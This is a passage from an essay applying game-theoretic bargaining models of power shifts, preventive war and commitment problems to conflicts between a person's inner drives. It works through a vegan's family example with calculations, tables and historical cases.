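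Suppose R gives up everything during those periods and afterwards takes only what it could win by force. D then gets 1 in each period of the concession phase and 0.52 in each later one. If the concession phase lasts five periods, D averages 0.629, slightly less than the 0.64 it can expect from suppression. With six periods, the average rises to 0.647, which is slightly more than suppression offers. In the six-period case, the vegan would eat no meat with his parents for six years, and after that the family drive would govern nearly half of his meals.

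Time with his parents might strengthen the family drive over the six years even if he never ate their food. But if he has to act on the drive now and then for it to grow, R cannot concede everything. Powell's general condition allows for a minimum that one party must receive in the current period. If R must receive a tenth of the benefits throughout the concession phase, D gets less from the peace, and the longest rise that justifies suppression increases from five periods to seven.

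### How small the steps can be

Spreading a shift over several periods makes peace easier, but a shift much slower than the one-step test suggests can still give D reason to act. In the shared example with a discount factor of 0.99, R's influence has to rise by about 0.255 to give D reason to act if all the growth comes in one period. If the growth lasts ten periods, a rise of 0.03 per period is enough, for a total of 0.3.

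With R starting at 0.2 and suppression destroying a fifth of later benefits, these are the smallest even steps that leave D with reason to act:

| Length of the rise | Smallest step, δ = 0.95 | Total rise | Smallest step, δ = 0.99 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.274 | 0.27 | 0.255 | 0.25 |
| 5 periods | 0.076 | 0.38 | 0.055 | 0.27 |
| 10 periods | 0.055 | 0.55 | 0.030 | 0.30 |
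| 20 periods | none | – | 0.018 | 0.35 |

There is no entry for twenty periods at 0.95 because R's influence would have to rise above 1.

A rise of 0.07 a year is much too small to pass the one-step test in the shared example. But four such years in a row would be enough with a discount factor of 0.99, and six would be enough at 0.95. The result therefore depends on how long a shift continues in the same direction.

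A person, then, can learn little from the size of the latest change. A man who notices that his work matters slightly more to him than it did last year has learned almost nothing about whether his other interests are in danger. He would need to know whether the change is nearly over or is the start of a long increase, as it might be for a trainee surgeon.

### Why the fight may come late

Krainin's condition shows that peace cannot last through the whole shift, but Krainin points out that war may come only after some delay. This brings the bargaining account closer to Power Transition Theory, an older school of thought that traces major wars to long-term changes in national power.

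Delay makes sense when the dangerous part of the shift is still to come. Suppose the vegan visits his parents a little more often for four years, and the family drive's influence rises from 0.20 to 0.24. In the fifth year he moves in with them, and its influence jumps to 0.6. Counting from today, this shift passes Krainin's test, because the influence reaches 0.6 after five periods, as before. But both drives do better to wait until the move is near.

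The reason is that a fight just before the move destroys less than a fight now. A fight now destroys a fifth of the benefits in every period from today, leaving the drives an average of 0.8 to share. If they compromise for four years first, they lose nothing during that time, and the average rises to about 0.837. The vegan drive's chance of winning falls slightly over those years, from 0.80 to 0.76, but the family drive can make up for that by accepting one meal in seven until then. Both drives then expect more than they would from an immediate fight. After the four years, the move is only a year away, the remaining jump easily passes the one-step test, and the vegan drive has to act or accept a much weaker position.

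The peace depended on the jump being some way off, so four peaceful years would have been poor evidence that the fifth would be peaceful. Someone watching him might think he had found a stable compromise and then inexplicably thrown it away.

When R's influence instead rises evenly, by 0.08 a year for five years, D has reason to suppress R in the first year but then loses that reason. After one year, R's influence is 0.28. Suppression would now be justified only if R's discounted future influence exceeded 0.53, but it is about 0.49 (0.95⁴ × 0.6). Part of the loss D wanted to prevent has already happened, and the rest is too small to justify suppression. If the vegan puts off the quarrel for a year, he may no longer have a preventive reason for it, even though his veganism is still losing influence.

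This odd result may matter more in practice than the exact thresholds, because people often put off unpleasant steps. A drive that could have gained by acting early may let its chance pass and then have good reason to accept its decline.

### When R makes every offer

As with a single shift, a case that fails Krainin's test may still end in suppression, because the test assumes that D keeps the whole bargaining surplus once R is strong.

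At the other extreme, R makes every offer and never gives D more than D could get by fighting. At the start of each year, D can then expect exactly its lock-in value, which falls as R grows. In the five-year example, each step lowers that value by 0.08 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.28 units, or 1.22 after discounting by one year. R can make up for this loss only out of the current year's benefits. A fight would give D an average of 0.64 in that year, so even if R gives up the whole year, D gains only 0.36. This is far less than the 1.22 D would lose by waiting, so D fights in the first year.

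For R to be able to compensate D, the yearly step would have to be no larger than about 0.024, and a rise of 0.4 would then take at least 17 years. The longest rises that still give D reason to act are:

| Who keeps the later surplus | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 periods | 28 periods |
| R | 16 periods | 87 periods |

If the rise takes between 6 and 16 periods at a discount factor of 0.95, whether the older drive suppresses R depends on how the two would share the surplus. R's power to dictate terms can bring about the fight. R would be safer while it grew if it could somehow leave the older drive a comfortable share.

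If the shift is slow, the vegan's shopping and cooking habits should fade slowly, which gives D more control over the terms than it would have after an abrupt shift. But the habits are unlikely to preserve the whole surplus for D, so the realistic limit at 0.95 is probably longer than five periods.

Preventive war can also occur during a long, slow shift if the rising state has to pay for each increase in its military power, as Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) found by adapting Powell's model. A war would settle the dispute and spare the rising state the expense of further arming, so the declining state has to compensate the rising state for that expense in every period to keep the peace. The payments may be small, but over enough periods they add up to more than the losses from a war. This resembles the earlier argument about the cost of holding a rival in check. It would apply to drives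 only if the rising drive's growth used up something, such as money or effort, that suppression would save.

Historical cases are of limited use in choosing between these models, because states often stay at peace when power shifts quickly. Frendem and colleagues note that even in a study that found a link between expected shifts and conflict, the shifts explained less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict. Speed alone is evidently a poor predictor of conflict among states, and there is no obvious reason it should be a better one within a person.

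### Choosing the length of a period

Nothing in a person's life corresponds to a "period", so whoever applies the model has to choose its length, and the result of the one-step test depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a drive rises by 0.4 over five years. If a period is an hour, the rise consists of nearly 44,000 steps of about 0.000009 each, and no single step could give D a reason to act. D does have reason to act at once if a period is five years, because the whole rise then happens in one step.

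Krainin's test removes most of this problem. It is equivalent to running the one-step test with every possible period length and keeping the result that is worst for peace. But the discount factor has to match the period. A factor of 0.95 for a year corresponds to about 0.99986 for a day. Two mistakes are easy to make:

- **Shortening the period without changing the discount factor.** If D discounted by 5 percent a day, it would give almost no weight to anything a year away. Practically every slow shift would then look harmless.
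- **Lengthening the period without changing the discount factor.** Suppose the rise takes ten years and someone treats the decade as one period with a factor of 0.95. The left-hand side of the condition comes to 0.57, well above 0.45, and suppression seems justified. The correct factor for ten years is about 0.60, which gives 0.36, and the case fails the test.

A one-time loss also needs a stated unit of time, because "one period's benefits" could mean an afternoon's benefits or a year's.

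The simplest remedy is to use dates instead of periods. In the shared example, D has reason to suppress R if a benefit at the date when R reaches 0.6 counts for more than 0.45/0.6, or three quarters, of the same benefit today. If the weight falls by 5 percent a year, it reaches three quarters after about 5.6 years, whether one counts in hours or decades. At 1 percent a year, it takes almost 29 years. The vegan would have to judge when his family's hold on him is likely to be strongest, and how much his veganism now responds to meals that far ahead.

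## When control passes back and forth between contexts

Suppose that instead of moving home, the vegan keeps his flat and spends some weeks of every year with his parents. His veganism determines nearly everything he eats in the flat, but at his parents' house his wish to keep the peace usually does. He expects this to continue for decades, so neither drive is rising permanently. Each is dominant in its own context and will lose control when the context changes.

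Under shard theory, contexts activate drives, so we would expect this pattern. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, an online proposal for quantifying the theory, describes a hypothetical agent with one shard that favours doughnuts and another that favours being thin. The doughnut shard outbids its rival by 10 to 1 in a room with a doughnut and is outbid by the same ratio in a room with a mirror. How often each shard prevails then depends on how many rooms of each kind the agent passes through. The proposal leaves open, as questions for experiment, whether shards can access one another's plans or make commitments.

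When control alternates, each drive has repeated chances to reward or punish the other for how it was treated, which favours peace. Each can also use its turns to do things that last after control passes back.

### Why patient drives can keep a truce

According to the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, sufficiently patient players who repeat the same game forever can sustain any division that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. A player who takes too much today loses the other's cooperation later, and if the player values the future enough, that loss outweighs the gain. Applied to drives, the theorem means a truce is possible even if nobody enforces it. The theorem doesn't guarantee a truce, because the same game usually has other equilibria in which the players keep harming each other.

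The theorem is consistent with Powell's condition, which cannot hold while lock-in values stay constant. Powell points out that these values are always constant in an unchanging repeated game, because the future looks the same from every period.

Alternating control can break this pattern. Powell's result covers stochastic games, in which each period's situation may depend on the previous situation, the players' actions in it, and chance. If a drive can secure more during its own turn than during its rival's, lock-in values rise and fall as the context changes, and the condition may hold at some point in the cycle.

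Whether a truce can hold therefore depends largely on what a drive can do while it is in control. If it can only undo the other drive's arrangements until control changes again, the other can retaliate, and the threat of retaliation can support a truce. But if it can make changes that outlast its turn, the other may have no effective reply.

### Locking in a choice before losing control

De Figueiredo (2001) models this difference in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*. In each period, one of two parties holds office, the first with probability γ and the second with probability 1 − γ. The party in office puts its own policy in place and decides whether to overturn its opponent's. A party gets 1 in any period when only its own policy is in place, 0 when only its opponent's is, and β when both are.

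For drives, a policy can be a standing arrangement. While he is with his parents, the vegan agrees to come to lunch once a month and eat what everyone eats. In his flat, he resolves to eat only plants and support an animal charity. Whichever drive is in control can leave the other's arrangement alone or cancel it. Suppose mutual tolerance is worth 0.7 to each drive. The two arrangements conflict slightly, but the total of 1.4 is well above the 1 that the drives would share if each always cancelled the other's.

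Very patient drives can compare long-run averages. If both always cancel, a drive that is in control for a fraction γ of the time averages γ, and the other averages 1 − γ. If both tolerate, each averages β. As Powell states the result, both prefer a truce when β is larger than both γ and 1 − γ. If β is 0.7 and the drives have equal turns, each averages 0.7 with a truce and 0.5 without one. Both prefer the truce until one of them is in control more than 70 percent of the time.

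The less patient the drives are, the more often the weaker one must be in control. If γ is the weaker drive's share of the turns, the stronger drive will tolerate it only when β > 1 − δγ. With a discount factor δ of 0.95 per turn, the weaker drive needs control about 32 percent of the time instead of 30. But if the drives discount by 5 percent a year and each turn lasts a week, δ is about 0.999, so the long-run averages are close enough in the vegan's case.

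Two other results make a truce look more realistic for drives. De Figueiredo shows that retaliation doesn't have to last forever. With equal turns, a discount factor of 0.95 and tolerance worth 0.7, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a truce. He also finds that cooperation is easier when the parties alternate on a fixed schedule, because a party that breaks the truce then faces retaliation in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.5, tolerance must be worth at least 0.75 with random turns but only 0.67 with fixed ones. A man who works away every other week may therefore find a truce easier to keep than one whose employer calls him away without warning.

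De Figueiredo then lets each party insulate its policy the first time it takes office, for example by writing detailed procedures into law. The opponent can never remove an insulated policy, but because the procedures are rigid, the policy is worth only a fraction α of its normal value to the party that created it, in every period. The vegan could do something similar during a visit by promising his grandmother, in front of everyone, that he will come to lunch every month for as long as she lives. He would find this promise very hard to cancel from his flat, but he could not easily change the date either.

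If locked-in choices keep 0.8 of their normal value, the long-run averages for very patient drives are:

| What the drives do | Drive in control half the time | Drive in control one time in ten | Drive in control nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tolerate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both cancel whenever they can | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| This drive locks in, the other does not | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
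| The other locks in, this drive does not | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Both lock in | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The 0.68 is the average of half a lifetime at 0.8, when the drive is in control and cancels the other's arrangement, and half at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, when both arrangements are in place. Tolerance is slightly better, so two drives with equal turns can leave each other's arrangements open to change. But if locked-in choices kept more than about 82 percent of their value, locking in would be better even with equal turns. If the truce fails for some other reason, each drive does best to lock in, and both end up with 0.56.

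When the family drive is in control only one time in ten, it cannot do enough harm to make tolerance worthwhile for the vegan drive, which would get 0.9 by cancelling everything and 0.7 by tolerating. The family drive can expect 0.1 if it leaves its arrangements open and 0.58 if it locks them in. It would still gain by locking them in even if they kept only 14 percent of their normal value. The vegan drive has no reason to lock anything in unless doing so loses less than a tenth of the value, because it will soon be in control again.

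Powell's condition leads to the same conclusion. The family drive can secure 0.58 by locking in now. If it does not, the vegan drive can secure 0.9 from then on. These claims add up to 1.48, but even perfect tolerance produces only 1.4. With equal turns, the claims are 0.68 and 0.5, which add up to 1.18, well below 1.4, so a truce is possible.

Both drives would have preferred the outcome in which the vegan drive tolerated the family drive. The vegan drive would then have got 0.7, rather than the 0.63 it gets once the family drive has locked in its choice. But if the family drive gave up its chance to lock in its choice, the vegan drive would have reason to cancel the monthly lunches as soon as he was back in his flat.

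This depends on de Figueiredo's assumption that a party can insulate its policy only the first time it takes office, which seems too strict for drives. The vegan could make his promise on any visit, so the family drive could hold off and lock in at the next visit only if the lunches were cancelled. A very patient vegan drive would prefer 0.7 to the 0.63 it could expect after a lock-in, so the truce could survive despite the unequal turns. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, cancelling would still be worth about 0.74, which is more than 0.7, and the truce would fail. Rare turns are therefore most dangerous when the opportunity to lock something in may not come again, as with a house for sale or a marriage proposal.

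In de Figueiredo's model, a close contest makes tolerance easier to sustain, and a lopsided one gives the weaker party reason to insulate its agencies. The political scientist Terry Moe had argued instead that uncertainty about future elections leads parties to insulate. De Figueiredo illustrates his argument with American tariffs. Republicans controlled both houses in eighteen of the thirty Congresses from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in five. Tariffs mostly went up under Republicans and down under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats passed a law that moved control over tariffs from Congress to the president, who was likely to favour freer trade whatever his party. The Republicans had not protected their tariffs in a similar way.

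One well-chosen case is weak evidence, but Powell also cites a more systematic finding by de Figueiredo. Fiscal conservatives in American states were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when their hold on the legislature was weak. However, these were organised politicians with legal help, and a drive may have no comparably reliable way to bind its successor.

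### Brief periods of strength

A drive may also have reason to act during a short period when its rival is unusually weak. Fearon (2004) uses this idea to explain why some civil wars begin and then last for decades. In his model, a government shares control of a region with local leaders who could rebel. The government is usually strong, but an economic crisis or the death of a dictator occasionally weakens it, and only then can the leaders start a war. The government would like to prevent war by granting the region lasting autonomy. But both sides can foresee that it will soon recover and have reason to take the autonomy back, so the leaders may fight while they can.

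A government that is often weak may honour the agreement to avoid another rebellion, but if it is rarely weak, that threat is too distant to restrain it. In discounted averages, Fearon's condition is that no peaceful agreement can last when the sum of two values exceeds everything there is to share: the rebels' value from fighting now, and the government's discounted value from the next period on if it never makes concessions.

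A simplified version with a single decisive contest shows how this could work for drives. Suppose the vegan drive is normally secure. But in an occasional bad year the man is ill and his parents look after him, and the family drive could then win lasting control with probability 0.6. As before, suppression destroys a fifth of later benefits and the discount factor is 0.95 a year. In a bad year, the family drive can secure 0.48 by forcing the issue. What the vegan drive can secure by conceding nothing once he recovers depends on how soon the next bad year is likely to come:

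- If one year in twenty is bad, the vegan drive's discounted claim is about 0.62. The two claims total 1.10, so no promise made during the illness can prevent a contest.
- If one year in five is bad, the claim falls to about 0.41. The total is 0.89, and a lasting compromise is possible.

The dividing line is about one bad year in eleven. So the vegan may be at greater risk of drastically changing his life during his first serious illness in decades than during one of many. This assumes that the family drive's influence reaches 0.6 when he is ill, and that whatever he does then lasts after he recovers.

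Fearon also finds that agreement becomes harder when rebels profit from the war itself, for example by selling contraband. The government then has to offer them more, and a larger concession gives it more reason to go back on its word later. The same could happen in an inner conflict. If a quarrel about food brings the vegan his mother's constant attention, it already gives the family drive part of what it seeks, so a compromise that promises calm family lunches has to offer that drive more than it otherwise would.

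Temporary strength can also make control swing back and forth repeatedly, without either side lastingly suppressing the other. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a country where a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control. A coup destroys part of that period's income, so it costs less in a recession, when income is lower. If the poor are in power during a recession, they can promise low taxes, but they cannot cut taxes below zero, so one period's concession may be too small to prevent a coup. Normal times will probably return in the next period, and once the threat of a coup has passed, the poor will have reason to raise taxes again. The rich therefore stage a coup during the recession.

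The poor have a similar opportunity when the rich are in power. They can threaten revolution during a recession, and temporary handouts may not satisfy them because the threat will fade. The rich may then have to give them the vote, which is a more credible concession because it shifts control of later taxes. A very unequal country can swing between democracy and rule by the rich, since higher taxes under democracy give the rich more to gain from a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Argentina, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1912, had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and returned to democracy in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

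For a person, the equivalent of a recession is a time when he has little to lose from upheaval. Someone between jobs has no career to interrupt, so a wish for adventure may lead him to give up his flat and go abroad. He could plan to take a job now and travel later, but once he is employed, that wish will have much less influence over what he does. Years later, a gap between contracts abroad might lead him back to a settled life in the same way. Neither move eliminates the other drive, and he loses something each time. An observer who saw only one move could easily conclude, wrongly, that one drive had taken control permanently.

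### Being in control as a first-move advantage

In the shared example, the family drive's influence went from 0.2 to 0.6 and stayed there. Suppose instead that it swings between these values every time the vegan travels. If he forces a lasting decision, the family drive wins with probability 0.2 in his flat and 0.6 at his parents' house. Each drive then has an advantage when it moves first.

Powell shows that such an advantage works in the same way as a shift in power. Suppose one side would win a contest with probability p + f if it attacked and p − f if the other side did, so that 2f measures the advantage of moving first. The first-moving side prefers a peaceful share x to attacking only if x is at least (p + f)(1 − d). Its opponent accepts the remainder, 1 − x, only if this is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). The two requirements add up to (1 + 2f)(1 − d), which is more than the whole when

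2f(1 − d) > d.

No division can then keep both sides from attacking when they have the chance. A side that bargains gives its opponent the opportunity to strike first, which shifts power by 2f. The condition is therefore the same as the one for a permanent shift between very patient parties, with 2f in place of Δ.

For the vegan, p is 0.4 and f is 0.2. The left-hand side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, more than the cost of 0.2. The vegan drive can secure 0.64 by acting in the flat, and the family drive can secure 0.48 by acting at the parents' house. These add up to 1.12, so patient drives cannot keep the peace through many trips. The vegan drive would regain its strength after each visit, but this doesn't help because the family drive could end the conflict during one.

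Being in control probably doesn't generally give a drive such a large advantage over lasting outcomes. If it did, almost any divided person would be unstable. A drive that decides today's dinner may be no closer to winning for good. The vegan can swear in his flat never to visit his parents again, but their next phone call may change his mind.

With d at 0.2, the advantage rules out peace only if f is greater than 0.125, which means that moving first instead of second raises a drive's chance of lasting victory by more than 25 percentage points. Irreversible acts that take only a few minutes, such as resigning from a job by email or sending a letter that ends a friendship, are the most likely to give an advantage that large. A waiting period reduces the advantage, because the decision then has to survive at least one change of control.

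### Personal rules and the cost of a lapse

Many people manage to live with drives that take turns, and Ainslie's theory of the will offers an explanation. He traces the will to recursive self-prediction, in which a person's forecast of his own later behaviour affects what he does now, which in turn changes the forecast. A personal rule uses this feedback. Someone who has resolved to drink only on Saturdays treats a drink on Tuesday as evidence that he will also drink on later Tuesdays. If he gives in, he therefore stands to lose the expected benefits of all those sober evenings rather than just one. Both drives get something from the rule as long as he keeps it.

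Ainslie's hyperbolic discounting shows why treating a choice as one of a series can restrain a drive that is already in control. Suppose a man can have a reward worth 60 now or one worth 100 tomorrow. Tomorrow's reward is worth only 50 to him today, so he takes the 60. Now suppose the same choice comes up every week and he expects to choose each time as he chooses today. Over seven weeks, always taking the smaller reward is worth about 79.4 to him today and always waiting is worth about 80.0, so he slightly prefers to wait, even though the temptation is as strong as before.

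This partly takes the place of retaliation in the folk theorem. Neither drive has to plan a punishment, because a lapse lowers the person's confidence in the rule, and both drives lose what depended on it. The truce needs a boundary clear enough for him to recognise a lapse. "Only on Saturdays" is easier to keep than "only when it matters", because almost any evening can be made to seem important.

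Such a rule is weaker when drives take unequal turns, for two reasons. First, a drive that is rarely dominant faces few similar choices, so little depends on any one of them. If the choice between 60 and 100 came up once a year instead of once a week, fifty years of later choices would add only about 0.5 to the case for waiting, far short of the 10 needed. Second, the person may decide that an unusual occasion is no evidence about ordinary ones. A man who drinks on his yearly fishing trip can reasonably expect to stay sober at home, so the lapse barely reduces his confidence.

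The drive that is usually in control has its own reason to give up the truce, since it gains little from the other's restraint on a few days a year. But if it cancels the rare drive's arrangements as soon as ordinary life resumes, the rare drive does best to arrange something that it can't cancel. For example, a man may long for the sea fifty weeks a year without acting on it, then sign a contract to buy a boat during the two weeks he is away.

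## When the drives can change the shift themselves

In every case so far, a drive grew or declined for reasons the bargain did not affect, such as a move, an illness or a change of context. But a compromise can also change the balance. If the vegan agrees to Sunday lunch with his parents, each lunch satisfies the family drive (R) and also gives it practice. After a year of lunches, he may find it harder to refuse a second meal each week. His veganism (D) therefore has to weigh the later effects of a concession as well as the immediate loss.

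### Concessions that strengthen the drive they satisfy

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) analyses this problem for two states that bargain over land. Land supplies soldiers and money, so a state that gives some up is weaker the next time they bargain. In each period, one state announces a new division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much land each held in the previous period. Because the second state can foresee all the later losses, it might seem to have reason to fight over the first small one.

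Fearon proved that it does not, provided that a small concession changes the odds only slightly, the states can divide the land finely, and neither enjoys gambling. Giving way brings the second state a period of peace but leaves it a little weaker. If the demand is small enough, the two effects together leave it no worse off than a war would. The first state does best to make the largest demand that meets this condition, because a war would hurt it too. It then makes another small demand in the next period, a method known as "salami tactics".

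Suppose R makes the demands, its influence always equals its share of meals in the previous period, and a fight would cause D a one-time loss, c, equal to one period's total benefits. With a discount factor of 0.95, R can increase its share by c(1 − δ)² = 0.0025 per period under Fearon's formula. R needs 160 periods to go from 0.2 to 0.6 and eventually gets everything, without D ever having reason to fight.

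If meals had no effect on influence, R could take an extra 0.05 at once but would have to stop there. So D resists each demand much more firmly when concessions strengthen R, but this only slows D's decline. A slow shift caused by outside events can give D reason to act if it lasts long enough, whereas here R can grow only as fast as D lets it.

Whether R keeps growing depends on how strongly its influence responds to indulgence. Let b be the rise in R's influence for each unit rise in its share, and suppose that equal shares give equal influence. The division at which neither drive has to concede any more is then

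x* = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b),

where x* is R's share. If b is 0.5, x* is 0.6, and the drives move toward that division from almost any starting point. If b is 1.5, x* is 0.4, but this is a tipping point. If R starts with more than 0.4, it keeps gaining until D has nothing. If it starts with less, it has to make the concessions and shrinks almost to nothing. Fearon finds a similar pattern under almost any bargaining procedure, as long as each side can always choose to fight and there are some divisions it would fight to change.

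For drives, b is probably low when indulgence satisfies a wish and high when it creates a habit. A man who misses his friends may miss them less after a weekend together, so an arrangement to meet once a month can last. Gambling is different if each evening at the casino makes the next one harder to refuse. A gambler might keep to one evening a month for years, but two a week would soon become five.

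Peace is harder to keep when a small concession causes a large shift in power. Fearon suggests that rivers and mountain ranges can create this problem between states, because an army that gets across may suddenly be able to conquer the rest of the territory. A promise not to use that advantage would not be credible.

For a person, a strict rule may work like the river. Its clear boundary makes it easier to keep, but may also make the first exception more dangerous. The vegan's first chicken dinner in ten years could matter far more than an eleventh in a single year, because after the first he can no longer think of himself as someone who never eats meat.

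If fighting causes a lasting loss and the conceding side sets the terms, Powell's threshold for a sudden shift applies here too, so the vegan drive has reason to fight only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in the shared example. It therefore has reason to fight if the first exception would raise the family drive's influence from 0.2 to 0.5, but does better to give way if the exception would raise it only to 0.4. When R makes all the demands, a much smaller jump is enough.

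Even a large jump is harmless if R is content with what it gets without crossing the line. R's lock-in value is 0.16, so R has reason to press for a meat dinner only if it gets less than 0.16 without one. The vegan could make up any shortfall in other ways, for example by staying longer and helping in the garden, and R would then have no reason to start a fight over the rule.

### Growth that a drive chooses

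A drive might also grow because it leads the person to do things that strengthen it, much as a state becomes stronger by building weapons. The political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that nearly all dangerous shifts between states happen this way, and that uneven economic growth is usually too mild and gradual to cause them. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short account of their work, gives the example of Japan and Germany in the 1980s. Their economies were growing rapidly relative to the United States', but neither country decided to build a powerful military, and the United States never considered them security threats.

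New weapons take years to build, so a stronger rival that can see the programme can attack before they are ready. The threat of that attack should deter the weaker side from starting the programme. Investments in strength that are fully visible and slow to pay off should therefore never lead to a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that such wars require uncertainty about whether the other side is growing stronger.

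The same reasoning applies to the shared example. If R stays at 0.2, it can expect between 0.16 and 0.36 in peace. If it starts rising to 0.6 and D notices in time, D suppresses it and R can expect only 0.16, so R has nothing to gain from growth that D can see.

Suppose D cannot tell whether R is growing. If R is not, peace is worth up to 0.84 to D. If R is growing to 0.6, peace is worth only about 0.54, because the present terms will last only one more period. Suppression is worth 0.64 in both cases. D therefore has reason to suppress R if it thinks growth is more than 66 percent likely. If the drives normally split the surplus evenly, a likelihood of 33 percent is enough.

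D will therefore sometimes suppress a drive that was not growing. If it acts whenever the probability that a drive is growing is 70 percent, and its estimates are accurate, it will be wrong three times in ten. Debs and Monteiro explain the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but he did not.

Another political scientist, David Lake, objected that practically everyone in the administration was convinced about Iraq, so there was hardly any uncertainty. If Lake is right, the invasion is a poor example of their theory. But the weaker party is in much the same danger, since a mistaken but confident rival will attack as readily as an unsure one.

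One drive can conceal its growth from another without planning to. This happens whenever something the person does strengthens R without triggering whatever leads him to protect D. Suppose the vegan starts driving to his parents' house every Saturday to help repair the roof. He thinks of this as a building job, so he never asks what he will be eating there in a year. He would have asked at once if he had planned a weekly family dinner. Disguised growth could even become common, because people tend to stop the habits they recognise as a threat and keep the others.

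False alarms are just as easy to imagine. A man who has given up drinking is invited to an old friend's wedding. He badly wants to go, perhaps only because he misses his friend, but he suspects that the reason is his wish to drink, and he ends the friendship to be safe.

The deterrence argument covers only growth that a threat can discourage. If the vegan moves home because his father is ill, or if a habit grows stronger just through repetition, D's readiness to suppress R will not hold R back.

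### Waste that keeps a drive in control

A drive can also protect its position without acting against its rival. Powell describes a country with two factions. The one in power takes the larger share of the country's resources and decides whether to fight another state or settle with it. A war destroys some of those resources, but winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. The faction may therefore choose war when a country acting as a single actor would settle, even though a settlement would leave the country as a whole better off.

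To apply this to drives, suppose whichever drive is in control gets 0.7 of the benefits and the other gets 0.3. The vegan drive is in control, and the man has two job offers. One is in an office where he would often have lunch with clients, which would give his veganism an even chance of staying in control. The other is at an animal sanctuary where all his colleagues would be vegans, which would raise that chance to 0.9. But the sanctuary pays so badly that both drives would lose by it, because he would have less to give to animal charities and could visit his parents less often.

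1. With the office job, the vegan drive can expect 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.
2. With the sanctuary job, it could expect 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 if nothing were lost.
3. If the sanctuary job destroys a fraction d of all benefits, the vegan drive can expect 0.66(1 − d). This is more than 0.5 as long as d is below about 0.24.

The vegan drive would gain from the sanctuary job even if the job reduced the total that the man's two drives could enjoy by almost a quarter.

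As in the other cases, both drives would prefer a deal. Suppose the loss is 10 percent. The vegan drive can then expect 0.59 from the sanctuary job, and the family drive 0.31. If the family drive could promise to take only 0.5 whenever it was in control, the office job would be worth 0.6 to the vegan drive and 0.4 to the family drive. But nothing would hold the family drive to that promise once it was in control.

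The temptation depends on how badly the drive that is out of control does:

| Share of the drive that is out of control | Largest loss the controlling drive has reason to accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39 percent |
| 0.3 | 24 percent |
| 0.4 | 14 percent |
| 0.5 | none |

So this kind of waste is less of a danger for a person whose drives treat each other generously. A risk that both sides end up with nothing also reduces the waste. In Powell's model, this happens to both factions if the country loses the war. If the sanctuary job had a one in ten chance of leaving both drives with nothing, the largest acceptable loss would fall from 24 to about 16 percent.

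Powell compares his factions with the elected governments studied by the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate. Such a government may pass up a good investment if it would lower the chance of re-election. It may also run up too much debt so that its opponents will be less willing to spend once in office. A man's wish for a settled life could similarly lead him to buy a house he can barely afford, which would leave him no savings for travel if his wish to travel later became dominant.

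### Ways to make peace hold

A rising drive has good reason to make itself less threatening. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do this. In his basic model, two states bargain over the sources of military strength as well as territory. They never go to war, however large or fast the expected shift, because the rising state can give up enough strength to make its promises credible. A large shift therefore does not by itself explain a war. Something must also have kept the rising side from giving up strength, or made doing so too harmful to itself.

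To prevent suppression, a remedy has to reverse the inequality in the basic test, (1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + Δ)(1 − d), or at least convince D that the inequality does not hold. The table shows what would be enough in the shared example if R concedes everything until the shift and D keeps the later surplus.

| Remedy | What it changes | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the shift | The weight of R's later claim, from δ to δⁿ | Six years instead of one |
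| Have R give up strength | The shift, Δ | A rise to 0.47 instead of 0.6 |
| Guarantee D a share of control | What R can take later, (p + Δ)(1 − d) | 0.62 for D instead of 0.52 |
| Enforce the deal | The same term, through a penalty | A penalty worth 0.10 per period |
| Make growth visible | D's estimate of Δ | A suspicion below 66 percent |

Slowing the shift works only if the change is spread out, since a postponed move still ends in the same jump.

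R must also be willing to wait. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's result, that concessions can keep the peace, can fail when the rising side is less patient than the declining one, because the rising side will not give up enough now for a better position later. Suppose the family drive discounts the future by 20 percent a year. Conceding almost everything for six years and then getting 0.48 a year would be worth about 0.15 to it. It can expect 0.16 from a fight today, so it has no reason to make those concessions.

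If R gives up some strength, both drives can gain a great deal. Suppose the vegan moves to his home town but takes a flat with its own kitchen. He eats with his parents three times a week instead of every night, and the family drive's influence rises only to 0.47.

- The family drive can later secure 0.47 × 0.8 = 0.376 per period, instead of 0.48.
- The vegan drive can expect up to 1 − 0.95 × 0.376 = 0.643 from peace, slightly more than the 0.64 from suppression.
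- The family drive can expect 0.95 × 0.376 = 0.357, more than twice the 0.16 it would get from a fight.

The family drive gives up about a third of its expected growth and ends up much better off. But this calculation assumes that the family drive would not take the whole surplus later, which makes peace easier. If it would, its influence could rise only to about 0.224 before the vegan drive had reason to act.

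States have made concessions of this kind. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy that would soon have overtaken Britain's. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limits along with Britain, Japan, France and Italy, which led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that many similar cases leave no trace, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never start to build. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming the British. A person may show the same restraint without noticing it. The vegan, for example, may look only at flats with kitchens and never seriously consider his old bedroom.

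Such a concession has to be hard to reverse. If the vegan can give up the flat whenever he likes, a stronger family drive may lead him to do so. Chadefaux also discusses several reasons why a rising side may be unable or unwilling to give up strength:

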